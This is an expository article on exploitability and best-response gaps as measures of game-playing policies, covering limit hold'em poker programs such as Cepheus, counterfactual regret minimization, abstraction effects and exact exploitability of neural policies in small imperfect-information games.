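# Exploitability and best-response gaps as measures of how rational trained policies are

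## Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

In game theory, exploitability measures how much a policy can lose to an opponent who knows it in full. It applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. To compute it, one holds a player's policy fixed, finds the opponent's most damaging reply, and compares the outcome with what perfect play would have earned.

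Researchers who train game-playing programs want a measure like exploitability because match results only rank programs against each other. Timbers et al. (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the ranking can change with the pool of programs taking part, and that head-to-head results are a poor guide when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Exploitability depends only on the policy and the rules of the game. It also measures one idea of rationality, in which a player falls short by the amount more it could have earned with the best available policy.

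### Games, policies and information sets

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to them at each point, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. The payoff may be chips won, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Shuffles and dice rolls count as moves by an extra player, called chance, whose probabilities are fixed. A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero. The possible courses of play form a tree that starts at the opening move, branches at each action and has payoffs at its tips.

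Many games hide part of the situation from the players. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck. A player holding the Queen knows that the opponent has either the Jack or the King, but not which. The player has to treat these two game states alike because they look the same. An information set is the group of all game states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action, and Kuhn poker has 12 of them.

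Games with simultaneous moves fit the same description. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a guide to a software library of games and learning algorithms, treats rock-paper-scissors as a game played in turns. One player writes a choice on a slip of paper and lays it face down, then the other does the same. The second player doesn't know what the first chose, so the three possibilities belong to one information set.

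A policy, which the poker literature calls a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every information set a player can face. It covers even situations that rarely come up, and an opponent looking for a weakness may steer the game into them. A policy can also randomize, and in rock-paper-scissors it has to, because an opponent who knows a fixed choice in advance wins every round.

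### The best response and the value of a game

Once the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent becomes part of the surroundings, as predictable on average as a deck of cards. The remaining player then faces an ordinary problem of earning as much as possible on average, and a best response is any policy that solves it. Write $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else, $\pi$ for all of them together, and $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s average payoff. The best-response gap is what player $i$ would gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

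$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which all these gaps are zero. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

Two-player zero-sum games have a further property that makes equilibrium especially attractive. Suppose player 1 has to announce a policy first and player 2 then picks the most harmful reply. Player 1 will announce the policy whose worst case is least bad. Now reverse the order, so that player 2 announces and player 1 replies. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that player 1 earns the same on average either way:

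$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

This number is the game value. A player who follows an equilibrium policy earns at least the game value on average against any opponent, even one who knows the policy but not the player's cards. This guarantee is why such a policy is called perfect play. It covers only the worst case, and a perfect player may well win less from a weak opponent than a player who tries to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

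### From the gap to exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is how far below the game value its average payoff falls against its worst-case opponent:

$$\varepsilon_i(\pi_i) = v_i - \min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, playing each action a third of the time guarantees an average of zero. Since the game is symmetric, neither player can guarantee more, so the game value is zero. Suppose a policy plays Rock with probability 0.5, Paper with 0.3 and Scissors with 0.2. An opponent who always plays Paper beats Rock half the time and loses to Scissors a fifth of the time, for an average gain of 0.3 per round. Always playing Rock would earn the opponent 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing Scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these figures, so nothing does better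 than always playing Paper, and the policy's exploitability is 0.3.

A policy can have a best-response gap of zero and still be highly exploitable. In the same example, suppose the biased player faces an opponent who plays each action a third of the time. Every policy earns zero against that opponent, so the biased player's best-response gap is zero. The opponent, however, could gain 0.3 per round by switching to Paper. The gap measures how much more a player could earn against its actual opponents, while exploitability measures how much a different, hostile opponent could win from it.

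Adding up the gaps of all the players gives a quantity known as NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi)$$

In a two-player zero-sum game the players' current payoffs cancel in this sum. What remains is the winnings of two best responders, one playing against each policy:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2')$$

The two players' game values cancel as well, so NashConv also equals the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities. This is convenient in practice because NashConv can be computed without the game value, which, as Timbers and colleagues observe, is in general as hard to compute as perfect play. "Nash gap" is a general name for any total of this kind that is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

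Authors define exploitability differently. Lanctot and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, as does *RSD-Poker* (2026), while *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses the term for the undivided sum. If both players in rock-paper-scissors use the biased policy above, NashConv is 0.6, so exploitability is 0.3 under the first definition and 0.6 under the second. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce published results, had to put the figures on one scale before comparing them. Anyone comparing figures from several papers has to do the same.

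The two seats in heads-up (two-player) hold'em poker are unequal because the order of betting matters, and Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has the advantage in the limit version. A single hand therefore has a nonzero value, and for a long time nobody knew what it was. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoided this problem by having the players alternate seats. Any advantage a player has in one hand goes to the opponent in the next, so the value of the pair of hands is zero. A program's exploitability is then its expected loss per hand to a best responder, averaged over the two seats, which is NashConv divided by two.

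### The poker unit

Poker researchers express these losses in thousandths of a big blind per game, written mbb/g, or mb/g or mb/h in older papers. The blinds are forced bets that open each hand. One player puts in the big blind and the other the small blind, which is half as much. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 0.75 big blinds, or 750 mbb/g. This is a useful benchmark because a program with a higher exploitability would lose less to its worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

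Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g. Smaller differences are hard to detect without playing many hands, because of luck. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues report in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a player who is 10 mbb/g stronger than an opponent would need over a million hands to be 95% certain of having won overall. An exact best-response calculation avoids this problem because it averages over every possible deal instead of sampling some.

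Exploitability is a much cruder measure in games without chance or hidden information, where the result is a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly the better player. For chess and Go, it also matters how hard the winning line is to find, which exploitability does not measure.

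### How large the games are

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes bet sizes and allows at most four bets per round. The no-limit version allows almost any bet size, up to all of a player's chips. Johanson (2013) measured the size of both in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, using the two-player versions from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) counted the legal positions on a full-sized Go board in *Combinatorics of Go*.

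| Game | Game states | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 3.16 × 10^17 | 3.19 × 10^14 |
| No-limit hold'em (stacks of 200 big blinds, $20,000) | 6.31 × 10^164 | 6.38 × 10^161 |
| Go, 19 × 19 | 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions | every position is fully visible |

The Go figure is not quite comparable with the others. Johanson counted every distinct sequence of deals and bets as a separate state, while Tromp and Farnebäck counted each board position once, however the players reached it. The Go figure would be vastly larger if it counted every sequence of moves separately.

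A game's size also doesn't track its difficulty very closely. In 2010 the poker competition multiplied its blinds and stacks by 50, so a stack was still worth 200 big blinds. Because players may bet any whole number of dollars, this increased the number of states from about 10^51 to more than 10^164. Johanson remarks that a program with $20,000 probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. Researchers therefore solve an abstraction, a smaller version of the game made by merging similar situations or removing actions, and use the solution in the full game.

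Exploitability is harder to measure exactly in larger games because the standard calculation visits every state. The calculation is barely feasible for limit hold'em and infeasible for no-limit hold'em and Go, where researchers can only test a policy against the strongest opponent they can find.

### Where the policies come from

Many of the policies that researchers have tested come from self-play, in which a policy trains against current or past copies of itself. The method needs no human examples, and the opponent improves along with the learner. But self-play can cycle. A rock-paper-scissors learner that always adopts the best response to its own latest version moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, and at every step the right opponent would beat it in every round. Fictitious play, a classic procedure, avoids this by having each player respond to the average of the opponent's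 past play. In two-player zero-sum games, those averages approach an equilibrium even while the latest responses keep changing. Lanctot and colleagues describe a neural version in which one network learns an approximate best response and another learns to imitate the average. Because both steps are approximate, researchers can't tell from the training method alone how exploitable the resulting policy is and have to measure it.

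Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in 2007, and this form of self-play became the standard way to build strong poker programs. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned over all the rounds so far by using the best single policy in hindsight. For each action in each information set, CFR tracks how much better that action would have done than the player's actual mix of actions. It weights these amounts by the probability that chance and the opponent would have brought play to that point if the player had been trying to get there, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. On the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. For example, a player who loses the first round of rock-paper-scissors with Rock against Paper has a regret of 1 for Paper, which would have tied, and 2 for Scissors, which would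 have won. It therefore plays Paper with probability one third and Scissors with probability two thirds on the next round. After many rounds, the algorithm returns each player's average policy.

Low regret leads to low exploitability for a simple reason. In a zero-sum game the two players' actual earnings cancel, so their average regrets add up to what best responders would win from the two average policies, and that is NashConv. Zinkevich and colleagues state the result as a theorem: if both players' average regret is below $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by abandoning the average policies. They also proved that after $T$ rounds a player's average regret is at most

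$$\frac{\Delta \, |\mathcal{I}| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of possible payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}|$ the number of the player's information sets and $|A|$ the largest number of actions available in any of them. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts its error in practice at roughly $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

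These guarantees hold for the game the algorithm plays, which is often an abstraction of the full game. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR for two billion rounds on an abstraction of limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10^12 states and obtained a policy exploitable for only 2.2 mbb/g by opponents confined to the same abstraction. An opponent who could use distinctions that the abstraction removed might have won far more, and in 2007 nobody could calculate how much.

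### The money pump

Decision theorists use the word "exploitable" in a different sense. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book defending expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice under risk), begins with an agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent starts with A and willingly trades it for C, then trades C for B. It then pays a small fee to trade B for A, so it ends up with what it started with, minus the fee. The argument is that preferences that lead to this result cannot be rational. Critics reply, among other things, that an agent with foresight would see the cycle coming and refuse the early trades, or that a resolute agent would stick to a plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* tries to rebut these replies.

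A money pump tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. Exploitability takes the preferences as given by the game's payoffs and tests how well a policy serves them against a hostile opponent. The biased rock-paper-scissors player prefers winning to tying and tying to losing, so its preferences are not circular, even though the rules about which action beats which are. It still loses 0.3 per round to Paper. A money pump also leaves its victim poorer than it began, whereas exploitability counts only losses beyond the game value. A perfect limit hold'em player who was never dealer could steadily lose money to an equally perfect opponent and still have zero exploitability.

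Low exploitability is not evidence that an agent's preferences are consistent, and an agent with consistent preferences can still be exploited at cards. Low exploitability shows only that, in one game with one set of payoffs, no opponent can win much more against the policy than against perfect play, or at least that no one has found such an opponent. This leaves open how much one can conclude about whether the policy is rational.

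## Exact measurement in limit Texas hold'em

The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006, and for its first five years nobody knew how exploitable any of the serious entries were. Most entrants were trying to approximate an equilibrium, but they could judge their progress only by match results. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues found a way to compute an exact best response to a limit hold'em program in about a day. They counted 9.17 × 10^17 states in the game, roughly three times the later count given above, and estimated that visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states per second.

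### The tree walk

The standard calculation walks through the game tree from the best responder's point of view. On the way down, for every hand the tested player might hold, the algorithm tracks the probability that chance and the tested policy bring play to each point. This is the reach probability. At the end of a hand, the algorithm multiplies each possible payoff by its reach probability and sums the results over all the states the responder cannot tell apart. On the way back up, it adds the values of the branches wherever chance or the tested player moves. Where the responder moves, it keeps only the highest value and records the action that led to it. The value at the top of the tree is what a best response earns. Averaging this value over the seats gives the exploitability.

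A decision in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, illustrates the arithmetic. Each player puts in one chip and may bet one more. Suppose the responder holds the Queen and faces a bet. The opponent's policy always bets with the King and bets half the time with the Jack. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so the reach probabilities are 1/2 for the King and 1/4 for the Jack. Folding loses one chip in both cases, so weighted by these probabilities it is worth −3/4. Calling loses two chips to the King and wins two from the Jack, so it is worth −1 + 1/2 = −1/2. Calling is therefore the best response, and its value of −1/2 is passed up the game tree. If the policy bet with the Jack only a third of the time, folding and calling would both be worth −2/3, so either would be a best response.

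### Cutting the work to 76 processor-days

Johanson and colleagues first changed the order of the sums. The tested player cannot see the responder's hidden cards, so those cards cannot affect what it does. The standard tree walk still looks up the tested policy again for each of the responder's possible hands, up to 1,326 in hold'em. The new method walks the public tree, which branches only on the bets and the shared cards, both visible to an onlooker. It passes down a list of reach probabilities for all the tested player's possible hands and returns a list of values, one for each of the responder's hands. A single lookup then serves all 1,326 hands. Lookups are slow when a policy fills many gigabytes of disk, and the researchers estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

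The algorithm also has a faster way to score the final states. Once all five shared cards are out, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so comparing every hand with every opposing hand takes more than a million steps. Because the payoff depends only on which hand is stronger, the algorithm can instead sort the hands by strength and move up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. Two players can't hold the same card, so for each hand the algorithm subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of that hand's cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. This gives exactly the same answer with 7.7 times less work.

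Before any shared cards appear, a two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades. If the tested policy plays the same way when suits are swapped, the algorithm can also save work by evaluating one deal from each equivalent set and multiplying the result by the number of deals in the set. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.

The remaining work can be split among many processors, because play after one flop (the first three shared cards) does not affect play after another. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and 1,755 flops differ by more than a relabeling of suits, which makes 12,285 separate subgames for each seat and 24,570 in all. At about 4.5 minutes each, they take some 76 processor-days, so 72 processors finish in just over a day. None of these shortcuts uses sampling or approximation, so the result is exact apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

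### The programs of 2010

Very simple policies give a sense of scale. Always folding is exploitable for 750 mbb/g, always calling for 1,163, always raising for 3,698, and choosing between calling and raising by a coin flip for 2,407. In 2007, a member of a poker forum had worked out the figure for always raising, and the new method reproduced it.

Johanson and colleagues then worked with the programs' developers to measure the exploitability of seven entries from the 2010 competition. They compared these figures with match results against Rockhopper. Johanson's doctoral thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), added match results against PULPO. All figures are in mbb/g.

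| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | +2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | +9 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | +1 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | +7 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | −32 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | – | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | −125 | 422 |

The match results have margins of error of 2 to 6 mbb/g, so the two figures for Rockhopper against PULPO agree. Five of the programs look much alike in these matches: the two versions of Hyperborean, GGValuta, Rockhopper and PULPO. None of them lost to Rockhopper or PULPO by more than 9 mbb/g, yet their exploitabilities run from 135 to 399. (Johanson and colleagues describe the first five rows as similar in match play, but GS6.IRO lost to Rockhopper by 37.)

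PULPO, by Marv Andersen, was the only one of the seven that did not aim at an equilibrium. It always takes the same action in the same situation, which makes it easier to exploit for an opponent who knows the policy but earns it more from weak players. The University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (CPRG, 2010) reported that PULPO won the event that rewards total winnings. Rockhopper won the event that eliminates the weakest programs in turn, and Hyperborean.IRO, the least exploitable of the seven, came third there. Part of PULPO's success came from its match against Littlerock, from which it won 125 mbb/g, while Rockhopper won 77 and Hyperborean.IRO won 70.

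Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent who did not know the whole policy in advance could win 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean. Their group's earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although its basic policy was exploitable for 235 mbb/g, nearly five times what a professional aims to win. Johanson calls Polaris "shockingly exploitable by human standards". The professionals had not found enough of its weaknesses to win.

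### When a better model gives a worse policy

Most of the exploitability of the programs produced with CFR came from abstraction. Their designers sorted hands into groups called buckets, and the program played every hand in a bucket the same way. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that finer buckets can give more exploitable policies, contrary to what everyone expected. They used Leduc hold'em, a game with two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings in which each player gets one private card and the players share one public card. In one abstraction, neither player could tell a private Jack from a private Queen, and the solution was exploitable for 272 thousandths of a small bet per hand. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 360. A game can have several equilibria, but choosing the least exploitable one in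 each abstraction still gave 272 for the coarse version and 358 for the fine one.

Waugh and colleagues also give an example small enough to work by hand. One player chooses A or B, the opponent chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the first player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability of B. The first player then earns 7 against a, $2 + 8p$ against b, $8 - 3p$ against c and $6p$ against d. The worst-case payoff is highest at $p = 8/9$, where the player earns about 5.33 against either c or d. Suppose a crude model of the game gives the opponent only a and b. Any $p$ of at least 5/8 guarantees 7 in this model, and each of these policies earns at least 3.75 in the full game. If c is restored, the only solution is $p = 6/11$, which guarantees about 6.36 in the model but earns only 3.27 in the full game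 when the opponent plays d. The more accurate model therefore yields a worse policy than any solution of the crude one. This happens because c punishes B, which moves the solution toward A, while d, which punishes A, is still missing from the model.

Johanson and colleagues looked for such reversals in limit hold'em and found them uncommon. With each of four ways of forming buckets, larger abstractions gave less exploitable policies. But they found a different problem when they measured policies at successive stages of training. CFR kept reducing exploitability within the abstraction, as it must in theory, but in the full game exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. They compare this to overfitting, in which a machine-learning system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

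Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) measured the effect in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, using two abstractions with 57 million information sets each. In one, exploitability in the full game fell to a low of 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes on 48 processors, then gradually rose to 305. In the other, it fell to 241 within an hour and ended at 289. This is probably because both players in the abstraction have the same blind spots, so long training teaches each to exploit weaknesses that a real opponent doesn't have.

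A gap measured in an abstraction of a game can differ greatly from the gap in the full game. Zinkevich and colleagues reported a gap of 2.2 mbb/g, but only within an abstraction. The 2007 version of Hyperborean, which the same research group also built with CFR, had a gap of 298 mbb/g in the full game.

### Altered payoffs and unrestricted opponents

Polaris provided further evidence that the equilibrium of an abstraction need not be its least exploitable policy. Poker players believe that aggressive betting earns more from weak opponents, even if it is a mistake in theory. To get aggressive policies, the Alberta group ran CFR on versions of the game with slightly altered payoffs. For a policy called Orange, wins paid 7% extra and losses were unchanged. For Peach, the bonus applied only when the opponent folded. The group expected these changes to make the policies more exploitable. Under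 the real payoffs, however, Orange was exploitable for 227 mbb/g and Peach for 228, compared with 235 for Pink, which came from the same abstraction with unaltered payoffs.

Two other altered policies, Red and Green, came from a smaller abstraction. Their exploitability was 257 and 264 mbb/g, against 267 for an unaltered policy of the same size. (The 2011 paper says that every altered policy beat Pink, but its figures show this only for Orange and Peach.) Johanson and colleagues then varied the winner's bonus from −25% to 25% in another abstraction. Of the values they report, a 4% bonus worked best, lowering exploitability from 267 to 261. They suggest that the altered payoffs may mask some of the errors that abstraction causes, but they did not test this explanation. Training with slightly wrong payoffs made these policies less exploitable under the correct payoffs, though only by 1% to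 4%.

The 2012 paper shows that the same abstractions could produce much less exploitable strategies. Waugh and colleagues had proved that refining a player's abstraction never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable if the opponent has no abstraction. This result seemed to have little practical use, because CFR would need 140 terabytes of memory to hold the unrestricted opponent in limit hold'em. The 2012 algorithm, CFR-BR, needs less memory because the opponent plays a best response through most of the game. The algorithm computes this response for one sampled set of shared cards at a time and then discards it. In the two abstractions where CFR's final strategies had been exploitable for 305 and 289 mbb/g, CFR-BR reduced exploitability to 93 and 61.

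The CFR-BR policies nevertheless lost to the CFR policies from the same abstractions, by about 25 mbb/g in one and 18 mbb/g in the other. A CFR policy is close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, so no other policy within that abstraction can beat it by much. CFR-BR reduces a policy's losses to unrestricted opponents, but the policy then wins less against opponents restricted to the abstraction.

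Johanson and colleagues hoped that CFR-BR might bring exploitability down to 1 mbb/g with a large enough abstraction. Later in 2012 they tried an abstraction that kept every relevant distinction in the first three betting rounds and grouped hands only in the last, which took about two terabytes of memory. Exploitability leveled off near 26.6 mbb/g. According to Johanson, this convinced the group that abstraction at that size would not be enough.

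### Cepheus

Bowling and colleagues therefore solved the game without abstraction and announced the result in *Science* in 2015. Their program is called Cepheus. Merging deals that differ only by suit still leaves 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, and ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes to store its regrets and policy. The team rounded and compressed the numbers to 10.9 terabytes and kept them on disk.

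CFR programs for games of this size usually update only a sample of the tree in each round, but CFR+ updates the whole tree. CFR is guaranteed to reach low exploitability only for the average policy over all rounds, but the team noticed that with CFR+ the current policy also approached zero exploitability. They computed the average as well, but it was more exploitable, so they kept the current policy. The run used 200 computers with 24 cores each and took 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days, or about 900 core-years. The team then used the accelerated best-response calculation to measure Cepheus's exploitability, which was 0.986 mbb/g.

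The same calculation puts the value of the game within a narrow range. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent. No dealer can average more than 89.7 mbb/g against Cepheus. The dealer's average winnings under perfect play must therefore lie between these figures. The difference between them is the NashConv of Cepheus's two policies, which is twice its exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, apart from rounding.

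### A lifetime of play

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution is a policy for each player that guarantees the game value from the opening position. They say "essentially" because their policy is still exploitable by 0.986 mbb/g, and they justify the word by asking whether anyone could detect such a gap by playing.

They imagine a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. This person uses the best response to Cepheus and never makes an error. The lifetime total is 200 × 12 × 365 × 70, or about 61.3 million hands. An earlier study put the standard deviation of the result of a single hand at about 5 big blinds. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, and 1.64 standard deviations mark the cutoff for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The smallest gap that a lifetime of play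 could be expected to reveal is therefore

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand}$$

or 1.05 mbb/g. Cepheus falls just below this. At 0.986 mbb/g, its perfect opponent would expect to finish a lifetime about 60,500 big blinds ahead, but with a standard deviation of about 39,200. That opponent would still end up behind roughly 6% of the time.

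The arithmetic is right, but the standard depends on one way of testing. It treats hands as independent, takes the standard deviation from earlier play and considers only the chips won. A computer could play many more hands than a person, and a hundred lifetimes of play would lower the threshold to about 0.1 mbb/g. The best-response calculation can distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player directly, without playing any hands. The threshold is still a sensible stopping point for a game in which people judge each other by their winnings.

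Bowling and colleagues also tested most of the older programs against Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent, for two million hands each. They used every deal twice with the seats reversed to reduce the effect of luck. Their 2017 account lists the average losses beside the exploitabilities, in mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
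| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

One program lost only 18.9 mbb/g to Cepheus, a nearly perfect player that doesn't seek out an opponent's weaknesses, but could lose 441 mbb/g to a best response. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed much finer buckets but didn't guarantee worst-case performance. An ordinary match would not have shown most of these differences, because the 95% confidence interval over 100,000 hands without repeated deals is 31 mbb/g, more than any loss in the table.

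Human visitors to the Cepheus website did worse than the programs. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets. They ranked the players on one set and measured their losses on the other, so lucky streaks would not inflate the top group's results. The top fifth lost 87 mbb/g. Nobody can calculate how exploitable these players were, because the best-response calculation requires a player's action probabilities in every situation, and a record of past hands doesn't supply them.

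## Exact gaps for neural networks and language models in smaller games

Researchers can query a neural network, unlike a person, for its action probabilities at every information set of a game, including those that never came up in training, and record them in a table. They then compute each player's best response to that table over the whole game tree, as Johanson and colleagues did for the limit hold'em programs. The result is exact however complicated the network is, because the calculation uses only its outputs.

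Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate exploitability by hand. Suppose an untrained network chooses between its two actions with equal probability, whatever its card. Moving first, a best responder can bet every hand and win 0.5 chips per hand on average. Moving second, it bets after every check, folds only the Jack to a bet, and wins 0.417. The network's exploitability is the average of the two, 0.458 chips per hand. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), which presents a library of games with hidden information, reports the same figure for random play in Kuhn poker and 2.374 in Leduc hold'em.

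Some policies take more work to tabulate. Fictitious play and related methods can return a collection of networks, and the player draws one at random before each game. To tabulate this policy, researchers average the networks' move probabilities in each situation, weighting each network by the probability that its own earlier moves lead there. A plain average would give too much weight to networks that rarely reach the situation. Programs that search before each move don't store move probabilities, so researchers have to run the search in every situation in the game.

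### Policy gradients against equilibrium methods

Many of the published exact scores for neural policies come from very small games, especially Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, consider this a poor test because a network in Leduc meets the same few situations repeatedly and succeeds by getting the action probabilities in them almost exactly right, while in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. They therefore wrote fast best-response calculations for five games with millions of information sets.

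In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one challenges the other. The remaining games are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which each player's moves are hidden from the other. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

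| Game | Game states | Information sets | Value to first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In Dark Hex, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the first player can always win, even without seeing the opponent's moves.

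To save memory, the code converts each policy into a list with one entry for every sequence of the player's own actions. The entry is the product of the probabilities of those actions. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists and the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events, the first player earns $x^\top A y$ on average. Exploitability is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\max_{\hat{x}} \hat{x}^\top A y - \min_{\hat{y}} x^\top A \hat{y}\right)$$

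On this scale, a policy with exploitability 1 loses every game to a best responder, whichever seat it plays. The lists are about a thousand times more compact than the game tree, and the code generates $A$ piece by piece instead of storing it. A calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware, while OpenSpiel's general-purpose version ran out of memory on all five games.

Rudolph and colleagues used this code to test a hypothesis about policy-gradient methods, which play many games and shift a network's probabilities toward the actions that turned out well. These methods can cycle in self-play, so researchers had developed alternatives based on equilibrium theory, and the study included four of them. NFSP is a neural form of fictitious play, and ESCHER adapts CFR to neural networks. PSRO repeatedly trains a best response to an equilibrium mixture of its earlier policies. R-NaD, which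 produced an expert-level player of the board game Stratego, adds a penalty for straying from a reference policy and periodically updates that reference.

The other three algorithms were general-purpose policy-gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). MMD's update rule is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, q(a) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

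Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first penalty keeps the policy random by keeping it close to a fixed reference $\rho$, here the uniform policy, and the second keeps each step small. PPO and PPG have comparable components, so Rudolph and colleagues expected them to do well too.

They tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, with three runs per setting, then ran the best five settings ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps. The three general-purpose methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO found exact equilibria in some runs of Dark Hex, but in each of the four board games, a best responder nearly always beat the policies trained with at least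 half of PSRO's settings. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

The best settings explain why earlier studies found policy gradients weak. The best weight on randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Researchers who used policy gradients as a baseline with default settings were probably testing a badly tuned version.

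The policies were still far from equilibrium. In a check on their code, Rudolph and colleagues used approximate best responses to measure MMD's exploitability at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. A variant of CFR that uses a full table instead of a neural network reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that MMD with a fixed uniform reference cannot reach zero exploitability even in theory, because the penalty always pulls the policy toward random play. R-NaD converges to an equilibrium in theory if every step is exact, but over 10 million steps with a neural network, that guarantee mattered less than how well each method learned.

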